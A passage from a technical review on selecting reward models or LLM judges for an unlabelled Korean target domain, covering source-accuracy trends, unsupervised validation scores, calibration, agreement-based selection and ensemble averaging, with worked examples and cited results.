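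They tested the method on intensive-care records by training a model at one hospital and estimating its error at others, using simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. The method had the smallest bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from the source. Its overall error was among the lowest, though corrections for only one of the two problems sometimes did about as well. In separate simulations, every estimator became more biased as the outcome rule changed between domains, or as labelling came to depend on an unrecorded variable. Labelling would depend on such a variable if lawyers skipped the pairs they found hard to judge. The method also still requires overlap, so it suits a change in the mixture of English questions better than a move to Korean.

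### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

Plain source accuracy can work even when its formal assumptions fail. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each one's source accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets the points lay close to a rising line,

Φ⁻¹(A_T) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(A_S)

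where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. The line explained 99.7% of the variance for 1,060 models tested on a new version of a standard image dataset, and 98.4% for 162 models of satellite images. Changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line, not off it.

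If all candidates lay exactly on a rising line, the one with the highest source accuracy would also be the best in the target domain, and the team would not need to know a or b. But a line that closely fits models of very different quality is less helpful for choosing among good ones. If the 20 candidates' accuracies in English are within two points of each other, small departures from the line could determine which is best in Korean.

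Some datasets had no such line relating source accuracy to target accuracy. On Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% source accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% on the target. Reward models with similar accuracy can diverge in the same way, as the 25 in *Helping or Herding?* did.

Source and target accuracy can even be negatively related. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. For nearly every network, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose over the epochs. This pattern disappeared when they kept only the ten-epoch models and plotted all the networks together. Earlier studies may have missed negative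 relations because they sampled models in this way. Researchers who keep only the models with the best source accuracy cannot see the trade-off.

Teney and colleagues found negative relations of varying strength between source and target accuracy on four of five further datasets. They attribute these to spurious features, which predict the label in the source but mislead in the target. A model that relies more on such a feature gains source accuracy and loses target accuracy. They suggest that mild shifts tend to produce a positive linear relation, that larger ones remove or reverse it, and that the most severe leave every model with low target accuracy. The team cannot tell from unlabelled Korean pairs which case it faces.

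Label noise can make source accuracy a worse guide to target accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained image classifiers on data with a spurious feature, such as a colour that usually matched the digit shown. Source and target accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. The two still rose together if training stopped before the models fitted the noisy labels exactly.

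Annotators of preference data often disagree, and response length can act as a spurious feature. Le and colleagues found that the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic Helpful but only 34% in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. A reward model that learned to favour longer responses from Anthropic Helpful would make errors on RAIL.

### The evidence from reward models

No published study appears to have fitted such a line for reward models. The closest evidence comes from Le and colleagues, who also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels produced by a smaller reward model. They used four training methods and tested every model on its source dataset and two others. One set of Qwen models reversed order completely (pairwise accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds):

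| Training method | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: keeps features close to the pretrained model's | 76.07 | 56.82 |
| Confidence: adds a term that rewards confident predictions | 73.44 | 57.85 |
| Naive: trains directly on the smaller model's labels | 72.68 | 59.39 |
| SEAM: the larger model writes reasons before the smaller one labels | 64.15 | 67.63 |

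Selecting by source accuracy here gives a regret of 10.8 points. Across 24 combinations of source, target and base model, the method with the highest source accuracy was also best on the target in nine, and tied for highest in one more. Picking one of the four methods at random would be right in six on average. The mean regret was 1.9 points for source accuracy and 2.4 for a random pick.

Much of the trouble came from SEAM, which behaved very differently from the other methods. Without it, choosing by source accuracy picked the best of the remaining three in 13 combinations, plus two ties, and its mean regret was 0.5 points, compared with 1.1 for a random choice. Source accuracy was therefore a better guide among similar training methods than between very different ones, but four methods are too few to establish a general relation.

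Le and colleagues also used source validation to decide when to stop training on HelpSteer3. Early stopping raised the Llama model's accuracy on the two target datasets by 2.3 and 1.5 points, but lowered the Qwen model's by 3.1 and 0.8 points.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives an example where source accuracy was almost no help in choosing between reward models. It compares a generative reward model with an implicit one, which scores a response using the probability that a language model assigns to it. In an experiment with mathematics data, their source accuracies were 97.9% and 97.2%. When the wording of the text changed, the generative model still scored 91.8%, while the implicit one fell to 51.5%, close to guessing.

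A team that uses source accuracy only to discard its weakest candidates, then compares the rest in some other way, may still discard the best one. In seven of the 24 combinations in Le and colleagues' experiments, the method with the lowest source accuracy was the best on the target.

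## Scoring a model's confidence and structure on unlabelled target data

Accuracy on English pairs does not show how a candidate handles Korean text. The team can also run its 20 candidates on the unlabelled Korean pairs and score them on signs of a good model, such as confident predictions or features that form clear groups. Researchers designed these scores for classifiers, mostly of images. Several change meaning when the classes are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better".

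### Confidence and diversity

A classifier gives each target example i a vector of probabilities pᵢ, with one entry for each of C classes. Prediction entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability, averaged over N examples:

E = (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

With two classes and natural logarithms, H is 0 when one class has probability 1 and 0.693 nats when each has probability 0.5. The validator picks the candidate with the lowest E, on the assumption that a model that separates the target classes well leaves few examples near the boundary.

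A model can also be confidently wrong. Musgrave and colleagues note that a classifier can have low entropy even if it puts every example in the same class. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, produced a similar failure with two small networks, one of which aligned its source and target features. The aligned network matched target points to the wrong source class and misclassified many points so confidently that selecting by lowest entropy would have favoured it over the unaligned one.

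Information maximization adds a term for diversity. In the form that Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) give in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, the score is

IM = H( (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ ) − (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

and higher is better. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, which is zero if every example goes to one class with certainty. A model that confuses two classes consistently can still score well, and the score favours even use of the classes when the true proportions are uneven.

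Batch nuclear norm (BNM) combines confidence and diversity in one number. It stacks the predictions into a matrix P with N rows and C columns and adds up the matrix's singular values:

BNM = ‖P‖_* = Σₖ σₖ(P)

In *Towards Discriminability and Diversity*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2020) show that the nuclear norm tends to rise when predictions become more certain and when they cover more classes. With two examples and two classes, entropy is zero whenever both predictions are certain, but the nuclear norm is 2 if the predicted classes differ and 1.41 if they are the same.

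Cui and colleagues proposed BNM as a training objective, and Musgrave and colleagues used it as a validator. During training, the loss on labelled source data penalizes diverse predictions that are plainly wrong, but a validator computed only on target data lacks that penalty. Methods that train on entropy or BNM also have an unfair advantage when the same quantity is used to rank the candidates.

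### Neighbourhoods and clusters

Soft neighborhood density (SND), which Saito and colleagues proposed to correct the failure of entropy, examines how target examples lie relative to one another:

1. Represent each target example by its vector of class probabilities, scaled to length 1.
2. Compute the similarity Sᵢⱼ of every two examples as the dot product of their vectors.
3. For each example i, turn its similarities to all the others into weights that add up to 1: Pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ_{j′≠i} exp(Sᵢⱼ′/τ), with τ = 0.05.
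4. Average the entropy of these weights: SND = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ.

Here high entropy is good, because it means an example has many equally close neighbours. Saito and colleagues assume that examples of the same class start out close together, so a good adaptation keeps these neighbourhoods intact. But SND is highest when the model gives the same output for every example, so they recommend also checking the loss on source training data.

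ClassAMI, from Musgrave and colleagues, groups the target features F with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and compares the groups with the predicted classes:

ClassAMI = AMI( argmax pᵢ , k-means(F)ᵢ )

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how much one grouping reveals about another. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A high AMI between the predicted classes and clusters in the target data suggests that the classes follow real divisions in the data. The score is misleading if the clusters reflect something else, such as the background of a photograph.

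### A threshold carried over from the source

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, estimates target accuracy directly. It takes a confidence score s, such as the largest class probability, and finds the threshold t at which

share of source examples with s < t = error rate on source examples

The estimated target error is then the share of target examples with s < t. If a candidate is wrong on 24% of the English pairs, t is the confidence that 24% of English pairs fall below. If 30% of Korean pairs fall below the same t, the estimated Korean accuracy is 70%. The estimate is correct if the share of Korean pairs below t equals the share the candidate gets wrong, even if they are not the same pairs.

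Garg and colleagues tested ATC mainly on images, but also on a two-class text problem, spotting toxic comments. Its accuracy estimates there were off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 16.8 points for estimates based on average confidence, or 11.0 after calibration on source data. When the target contained kinds of examples missing from the source, ATC's average error rose from 4.2 to 11.4 points on one image dataset and from 10.3 to 18.3 on another. Questions about Korean law might be new in this sense. The error would not change the ranking if it were the same for every candidate, but nothing guarantees that.

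### A round trip through the target

Reverse validation, also called circular validation, tests whether the source labels survive a trip to the target domain and back:

1. Adapt a model from the labelled source data to the unlabelled target data.
2. Use it to label the target examples.
3. Train a second model in the opposite direction, with these target labels and with the source data treated as unlabelled.
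4. Score the second model's accuracy on the true source labels.

If the first model labels the target data badly, the second should learn a poor rule and do badly on the source data. The procedure doubles the training compute and compares training runs, not checkpoints within a run. Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) left it out of the deep-network tests in *SKADA-Bench* because of the compute it needs. For 8-billion-parameter reward models, it would mean a second training run for every setting.

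Reverse validation fails to detect mistakes that the second model reverses. In Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, aligned features swap the two classes, so the first model labels every target example wrongly. If the second model learns the same features, it swaps the classes again and recovers every source label. Reverse validation would then give a score of 100% to a first model with 0% target accuracy.

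### What the scores measure on preference pairs

None of these works applies its score to preference pairs. The derivation below is new and uses only the definitions above and the Bradley–Terry formula.

For two responses a and b, the margin is m = r(x, a) − r(x, b), and p = σ(m) is the predicted probability that a is better. The pair is a two-class example with the prediction (p, 1 − p). Since the order is arbitrary, it makes sense to count every pair twice, once in each order. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, does this when measuring calibration.

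Multiplying all of a candidate's rewards by a positive constant changes the entropy but not the ranking of responses or the pairwise accuracy. A margin of 0.5 gives p = 0.62 and an entropy of 0.663 nats. Multiplying the rewards by four gives a margin of 2, p = 0.88 and an entropy of 0.365 nats. A large enough multiplier brings the entropy of any candidate without ties close to zero.

The diversity term of information maximization does not help. A pair contributes p in one order and 1 − p in the other, so the average prediction is always one half and its entropy is always log 2. That leaves

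IM = log 2 − E

which ranks candidates exactly as entropy does. Counting each pair once in a random order makes almost no difference with thousands of pairs.

For BNM, N pairs in both orders give a matrix with 2N rows. Each row splits into two perpendicular parts:

(p, 1 − p) = ½ (1, 1) + ½ (2p − 1) (1, −1)

The coefficient 2p − 1 changes sign when the order is reversed, so the coefficients add up to zero over the whole matrix. The singular values are therefore the sizes of the two parts:

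BNM = √N + √( Σᵢ (2pᵢ − 1)² )

The first term is the same for every candidate. The second depends only on how far each probability is from one half, so it measures only confidence. BNM and entropy can still rank two candidates differently because they give different weight to very confident predictions, but scaling up the rewards improves both scores.

Suppose candidate A's margins are all 0.5 in size and candidate B's are all 2. A is right on 75% of 5,000 Korean pairs and B on 65%.

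| Validator | Better if | Candidate A (75% accurate) | Candidate B (65% accurate) | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Lower | 0.663 | 0.365 | B |
| Information maximization | Higher | 0.030 | 0.328 | B |
| BNM | Higher | 88.0 | 124.6 | B |
| SND | Higher | 8.83 | 8.52 | A |

B's confidence is 88% but its accuracy is 65%, so the first three validators selected an overconfident model over a more accurate one. SND picks A only because A's margins are smaller. SND would reach its maximum of 9.21 for a reward model that gave every response the same score. If the two accuracies were swapped, every validator score in the table would stay the same.

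ClassAMI uses only which response wins, so it does not depend on the size of the rewards. The team could cluster the differences between the two responses' internal features, but the clusters would then reflect whatever distinguishes the responses most, which may be length. In that case, a candidate that always prefers the longer answer could score close to 1.

The five scores (entropy, information maximization, BNM, SND and ClassAMI) also can't detect whether a model's preferences are reversed. Reversing the sign of every Korean reward turns an accuracy of 70% into 30% but changes none of the scores. When each pair is counted in both orders, the reversed model produces the same set of predictions, and AMI doesn't depend on how the groups are named. The English labels can reveal a candidate that is reversed in both languages, but not one that is reversed only in Korean.

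ATC and reverse validation use the English labels, and neither depends on the scale of the rewards. For a preference pair, ATC compares the size of the margin with a threshold set on the English data. Multiplying the rewards by a constant scales both equally, so the comparison doesn't change. In reverse validation, the second model learns only which response the first one preferred. But like importance weighting, neither method can detect preference shift.

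Unlike a scalar reward model, an LLM judge reads both responses together, so its verdict may depend on their order. If a judge always chooses the response shown first, its average prediction is (1, 0) and its diversity term is zero. Information maximization and BNM can therefore detect position bias in LLM judges.

### Calibrating on source pairs

Temperature scaling can remove the effect of reward size on a candidate's confidence. The team replaces p = σ(m) with σ(m/T) and chooses, for each candidate, the temperature T that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss on held-out English pairs. If a candidate's rewards are four times larger, its best T is also four times larger, and the probabilities stay the same.

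Calibration also gives entropy a clearer meaning. Let yᵢ be 1 if annotators preferred response a and 0 otherwise. For any T,

Bradley–Terry loss − entropy = (1/(NT)) Σᵢ mᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

The sum is zero at the best temperature, so the entropy equals the loss on the English pairs. On the Korean pairs, where the team cannot compute the loss, the entropy is an estimate of it. The estimate is correct if the English temperature is also the best one for Korean.

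If candidates A and B are each as accurate in English as in Korean, calibration changes their entropies to 0.562 and 0.647, and the validator now picks A. In this simple case, though, the scores provide the same information as English accuracy. They add information only if a candidate's margins shrink in Korean when it makes more mistakes there.

Evidence on whether a reward model stays calibrated in a new domain is mixed. *RewardUQ* selected settings with a calibration error of at most 0.05 on one preference dataset, then tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. The error stayed below 0.1 for the two model sizes it examined in detail. But LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model that became overconfident on translated responses. A model like that would need a higher temperature in Korean than in English, so its entropy on Korean data would be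 too low if the temperature were set on English data.

Overconfidence can also vary with the text being scored. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models, which estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed, consistently overestimated success. They did so more on harder problems and when a weaker language model had written the solution. If the candidates' overconfidence grows by different amounts in Korean, calibrating them in English will not make their entropies comparable there. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to give calibrated confidence on mathematics problems. Their calibration error on two other question sets was lower than that of the best single-confidence baseline, but gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.

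The team could calibrate a generative judge on the target data itself. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) replaces correctness labels with self-consistency, the share of a model's sampled answers that agree. Self-consistency tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset. The team could likewise sample several verdicts on each Korean pair and measure how often they agree. This doesn't work for a scalar reward model, which normally returns the same score every time. Agreement also wouldn't expose a judge's steady preference for long answers, because its verdicts would be consistent even when they were wrong.

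### Evidence from reward models and LLM judges

No published study appears to have used these scores to choose among reward models for an unlabelled domain. Ericsson and colleagues tested validators outside classification, on models trained to predict the position of a digit in an image. They grouped the numerical outputs into classes so that the validators could work. Correlations between the 15 validators' scores and true performance ranged from −0.31 to 0.17, so none was reliable.

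Studies of reward models show that confidence can separate a model's good verdicts from its bad ones. In *WildReward* (2026), accuracy rose to 87% on the pairs with margins above 0.2, which were about half of the total. The model's calibration error was below 3% after it was calibrated with labels from the same benchmark. But choosing a reward model requires comparing confidence between models, which is harder. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration errors of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2% for three models of the same size, measured on broad quality grades, so the same confidence would correspond to a different accuracy in each model.

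Entropy can also mislead when candidates differ in size or training method. *RewardUQ* found that the probabilities of smaller reward models clustered around one half, and attributed the limited gains from larger models partly to overconfidence. Entropy would therefore tend to favour larger candidates whether or not they were more accurate. Le and colleagues' confidence method, which rewards confident predictions, should also lower entropy whether or not it improves accuracy.

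An LLM judge's raw confidence can be nearly useless. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had language models choose the more relevant of two texts. Their average confidence was almost the same for right and wrong choices. In about 75% of the cases where a model reversed its choice after the texts were swapped, its confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also found that judges' confidence considerably overstated their accuracy.

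Averaging over the two orders partly fixes this. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) ask the judge about each pair in both orders and compute the entropy of the averaged preference. If a judge gives 97% to whichever response comes first, response a gets 97% in one order and 3% in the other. The average is 50%, so the entropy is at its maximum. This score beat standard confidence measures on several pairwise benchmarks, both in calibration and in separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Those tests don't show whether the score helps in choosing between judges.

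A perfectly calibrated judge should still have high entropy on pairs where experts disagree. If Korean lawyers would split 60 to 40 on a pair, the right prediction is 60%, which has an entropy of 0.673 nats. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) shows that the entropy of a judge's predicted labels is the sum of the judge's ignorance and the experts' own disagreement. It also tested a frontier model on dice with known biases and found that the model's stated confidence did not predict its actual error.

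Average confidence may still be informative for some models. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), GPT-4o's average confidence on unlabelled examples correlated strongly with its performance across tabular tasks, but the correlation was much weaker for the other language models. Even GPT-4o's correlation is for one model across many tasks, whereas the Korean team has one task and 20 models.

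## Agreement between candidates, and averaging them instead of choosing

Besides scoring each candidate's confidence separately, the team can compare its 20 candidates' verdicts on the Korean pairs and favour the candidates that agree most with the rest. This works if the candidates' mistakes are unrelated, but it can fail badly if they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes also limit what the team can gain by averaging the candidates instead of choosing one. The algebra below applies directly to preference pairs, but the tests of choosing by agreement used image and text classifiers. Most of the evidence on averaging comes from reward models.

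### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two candidates have accuracies p and q on the Korean pairs and make independent errors, so knowing that one is right about a pair does not change the chance that the other is. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives an agreement rate of

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is a candidate's edge over guessing. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. With three candidates there are three agreement rates and three unknown edges, so the team can solve for all of them. Write e₁ for the edge of candidate 1 and c₁₂ for 2a − 1 between candidates 1 and 2. The other two edges cancel in

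e₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

For example, three candidates with true accuracies of 80%, 70% and 65% have edges of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If their errors are independent, candidates 1 and 2 agree on 62% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 59%, and 2 and 3 on 56%, so the values of c are 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12. The formula gives e₁ = √(0.24 × 0.18 / 0.12) = 0.6, an accuracy of 80%, and recovers the other two accuracies in the same way.

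Now suppose candidates 2 and 3 both favour long answers. Their accuracies stay the same, but they are wrong together on 17.5% of pairs instead of 10.5%, and their agreement rises from 56% to 70%. The estimates change completely:

| Candidate | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when 2 and 3 share a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 87% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 77% |

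The best candidate now comes last, and the team would deploy candidate 2, with a regret of 10 points. The formula treats the extra agreement between candidates 2 and 3 as evidence that both are accurate, and rates candidate 1 lower because it disagrees with them.

Errors can also coincide because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose every candidate is right on 95% of the easy half of the pairs and 55% of the hard half, or 75% overall. Two such candidates agree on 70.5% of pairs, so the formula gives an accuracy of 82%. All the estimates are too high by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. A bias that only some candidates share is a bigger problem for selection because it can change the ranking.

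With 20 candidates, the team has 190 agreement rates and only 20 unknowns, so it can test the assumption that errors are independent. If they are, any four candidates must satisfy c₁₂ × c₃₄ = c₁₃ × c₂₄, apart from sampling error. A clear failure shows that some errors are related, but a pass doesn't prove that they are independent, because the equations fit just as well when all the candidates track something other than Korean preferences. For example, if every candidate prefers the longer answer with occasional independent slips, the solution measures how closely each one follows length.

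Agreement reveals one fault that confidence scores miss. A candidate whose preferences are reversed only in Korean will agree with sound candidates less than half the time. If most of the candidates are reversed, though, the sound ones look like the exceptions. Replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p leaves all the agreement rates unchanged, so the team has to assume that most candidates do better than guessing.

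Statisticians have used this kind of reasoning since 1979, when Dawid and Skene proposed a model for combining doctors' judgements of patients. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to classifiers by giving each one a table showing how likely each verdict is for each true class. A scalar reward model needs only one number, its accuracy, because swapping the two responses swaps its verdict. An LLM judge that favours the response shown first needs the full table, because its accuracy depends on where the better response appears.

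### Choosing the candidate closest to the consensus

Ensemble-based validation (EnsV) does not estimate the accuracies. It uses the candidates' combined prediction in place of the missing labels, as Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*:

1. For each target example, average the class probabilities from all the candidates.
2. Treat the class with the highest average as the true label.
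3. Compute each candidate's accuracy against these labels and pick the highest.

Averaging probabilities on preference pairs gives too much weight to candidates with large rewards. If the probability that response a is better is 99% under one candidate and 30% under two others, the average is 53%, so the label follows the first candidate even though the other two disagree. The team can avoid this by giving each candidate one vote.

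With majority voting, the three candidates from the earlier example match the majority on 82.5%, 79.5% and 76.5% of pairs when their errors are independent, which ranks them correctly. When candidates 2 and 3 share a bias, the figures become 75.5%, 86.5% and 83.5%, so EnsV wrongly picks candidate 2, as the formula did.

Hu and colleagues prove that the averaged prediction has a lower log loss than the worst candidate, and argue that EnsV therefore avoids picking the worst. But their proof covers the average, not the candidate that best matches it. Suppose two of three candidates are identical and 65% accurate, while the third is 80% accurate. The majority prediction always matches the identical pair, so EnsV picks one of them. Hu and colleagues list pools made up mostly of poor models as one of EnsV's limitations. Nearly identical candidates are common in practice, because checkpoints saved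 close together in one training run make similar predictions. If 15 of the team's 20 candidates came from one run, the consensus would mostly reflect that run's checkpoints.

In experiments on 172 image-classification tasks, EnsV never picked the worst candidate, while each of the eight other validators did so at least three times. On a benchmark with 65 kinds of object, the models it chose averaged 70.4% accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the best available and 60.3% for the worst. Most of the candidate pools contained about seven models that differed in one hyperparameter of one adaptation method, so large groups of nearly identical models from one run could not outweigh the rest.

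Kay and colleagues tested EnsV on 26 tasks with larger and more varied pools, and it did worse. Its regret was 14.8 points on RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another, and 13.1 on the tumour images of Camelyon17. By their figures, regret averaged 5.8 points on the eight tasks with two classes and 2.0 on the 18 with more.

Part of the difference may come from the number of possible wrong answers. Suppose two models are each 70% accurate and make independent errors. With two classes, they agree 58% of the time, and 84% of their shared answers are right. With 126 classes and evenly spread errors, two wrong models almost never give the same answer, so more than 99% of their shared answers are right. A preference pair has only two possible verdicts, so agreement is weak evidence even when the models share no bias. The pools of models also differed between tasks, so the number of classes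 may not explain the whole gap.

One remedy for nearly identical candidates is to limit how much each training method contributes to the consensus. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) use 13 validators to select checkpoints from each adaptation algorithm, one per validator. They average the selected checkpoints' predictions across algorithms, then choose the checkpoint from the entire pool that agrees best with that average. Every algorithm has the same weight in the average, however similar its checkpoints are.

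They tested this on brain scans and chest X-rays from new hospitals and datasets, always with two classes. Each pool held nine algorithms with 150 checkpoints apiece. Average target accuracy, giving both classes equal weight:

| Selection by | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DEVN, the best single validator | 81.5% |
| Consensus of validators' nominees, ignoring algorithms | 81.7% |
| Consensus of all checkpoints | 83.0% |
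| Two-stage consensus | 84.5% |
| Target labels (oracle) | 90.8% |

The two-stage method beat the leading single validators in five of seven transfers, but its average regret was still more than six points. Nominations helped only when they were made separately for each algorithm. Xiong and colleagues suggest that without this restriction, a validator tends to nominate models trained on an objective similar to its own score, which makes the consensus less diverse.

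A version for reward models would need different nominators, because entropy, information maximization and batch nuclear norm all measure only confidence on preference pairs. One overconfident model could therefore get three of the 13 votes.

### Agreement on the line

Source and target accuracy sometimes fall on a straight line after the probit transform Φ⁻¹, but fitting that line requires target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when neural networks follow such a line, the agreement between pairs of them follows nearly the same one:

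Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(source agreement)

The 190 agreement rates need no labels, so the team can fit α and β to them and then apply the same values to accuracy. Suppose candidates that agree on 84% of English pairs agree on 76% of Korean ones, and those that agree on 69% of English pairs agree on 62% of Korean ones. The line through these points has α ≈ −0.1 and β ≈ 0.8. A candidate with 90% accuracy in English would have an estimated accuracy of 82% in Korean.

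When β is positive, this calculation ranks the candidates the same way English accuracy does, so it cannot correct a bad ranking. It does estimate how much accuracy will fall in the deployment domain, and it gives some warning when English accuracy is a poor guide. In the networks studied, when accuracy showed no clear line, as on Camelyon17, neither did agreement. *Agreement-on-the-Line* presents the match between the lines as a pattern found in many experiments, not a universal rule.

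Fine-tuned language models need more care, because models that start from the same pretrained weights may remain too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned many copies of one pretrained model, varying one source of randomness at a time along with the length of training. The copies differed in the random starting values of their output layer, the order of the training data, or the subset of data used. Average error of the resulting performance estimates, as a percentage of true performance:

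| Target data | Random output layer | Data order | Data subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 11.7 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| Corrupted photographs | 14.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |

Models that differed only in data order or subset agreed almost as often on target data as on source data, so their agreement did not reveal much of the loss in accuracy. Combining language models from several families worked better. When GPT, OPT and Llama models were combined, the error in estimated accuracy on SNLI fell to between 2% and 3%, compared with 6.3% for average thresholded confidence. Without fine-tuning, agreement between different pretrained models did not give reliable estimates.

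A scalar reward model usually starts with a random output layer, so training runs with different seeds may be diverse enough for this method. Checkpoints from a single run share the same starting layer, so they may be too similar. The experiments covered classification and question answering, not preference pairs. Agreement rates also cannot reveal preference shift, because they do not depend on the labels.

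### How much reward models have in common

The most detailed study of agreement between reward models is *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues at Google. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in dialogue, and writing summaries that stay faithful to a news article.

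The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 points depending on size and task, so a team would have almost no reason to prefer one over another on this measure.

Their choices among new responses from a language model were much less uniform. The researchers measured how often two reward models picked the same best response, for summaries and dialogue and across all three sizes:

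| Responses to choose from | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78–81% | 86–90% | 50% |
| 16 | 39–45% | 55–70% | 6% |
| 32 | 32–37% | 47–64% | 3% |

When choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Each model also overrated its own choices. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models from different runs gave them 2.35.

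The row for two responses also tests whether the models' errors are independent. The smallest summarization models were about 66% accurate on labelled pairs, so if their errors were independent, two models would agree 55% of the time. Models from different pretraining runs agreed on 81% of pairs, and models from the same run on 90%. Putting these rates into the independence formula gives accuracy estimates of 89% and 95%, compared with the measured 66%.

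This gap may have causes besides shared mistakes. Noise in human labels lowers measured accuracy without lowering agreement between models, and the researchers measured agreement on different pairs from the labelled ones. But neither explains the difference between 81% and 90%. The accuracies were nearly equal, so the extra agreement must come largely from the shared pretraining. A team that chose by consensus would favour candidates built from the most common pretrained model.

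Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures and developers differed. A panel of the strongest LLM judges may therefore provide fewer independent opinions than it has members.

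### Averaging scores instead of choosing

The team can deploy several candidates as an ensemble and average their scores instead of choosing one. *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation* (2023) applies the same idea to domain adaptation. It combines models trained with different settings and tests this with 11 adaptation algorithms.

In any domain, averaging the candidates' margins gives a Bradley–Terry loss no higher than the expected loss from picking one candidate at random. This is because the loss is a convex function of the margin between two responses, so the loss of the average margin is never higher than the average of the candidates' losses. The guarantee holds whatever Korean annotators prefer and however the candidates' errors are related.

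There is no such guarantee for accuracy. If three candidates are each right on a different one of three pairs and wrong on the other two, a majority vote is wrong on all three pairs. Majority voting does better in more typical cases. In the earlier example, a majority vote of the three candidates is right on 80.7% of pairs if their errors are independent, slightly better than the best candidate. When candidates 2 and 3 share a bias, the vote is right on 76.5% of pairs, which is 3.5 points below the best candidate but 6.5 points above the one that agreement-based selection would choose.

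The gain from adding more members depends on how closely their errors are related. Suppose each of m reward models makes errors in its margins with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of the average has variance

s² × ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/m )

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance to 60% of s², and adding more members cannot reduce it below 50%. Averaging does not reduce an error that every member makes to the same degree, such as a fixed bonus for long answers.

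Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of m reward models:

- The mean, (1/m) Σₖ rₖ(x, y).
- The worst case, minₖ rₖ(x, y), which accepts a response only if every member scores it well.
- The mean minus λ times the variance of the members' scores, which penalizes responses on which they disagree.

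All three need scores on comparable scales, and the worst case also needs a common zero point. Bradley–Terry training does not set one, because it uses only differences between scores. If one member scores every response to a prompt 10 points below the others, it alone determines the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty, η(r⁺ + r⁻)², that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. The Korean team's candidates come from different training methods, so the team would have to standardize their scores before averaging.

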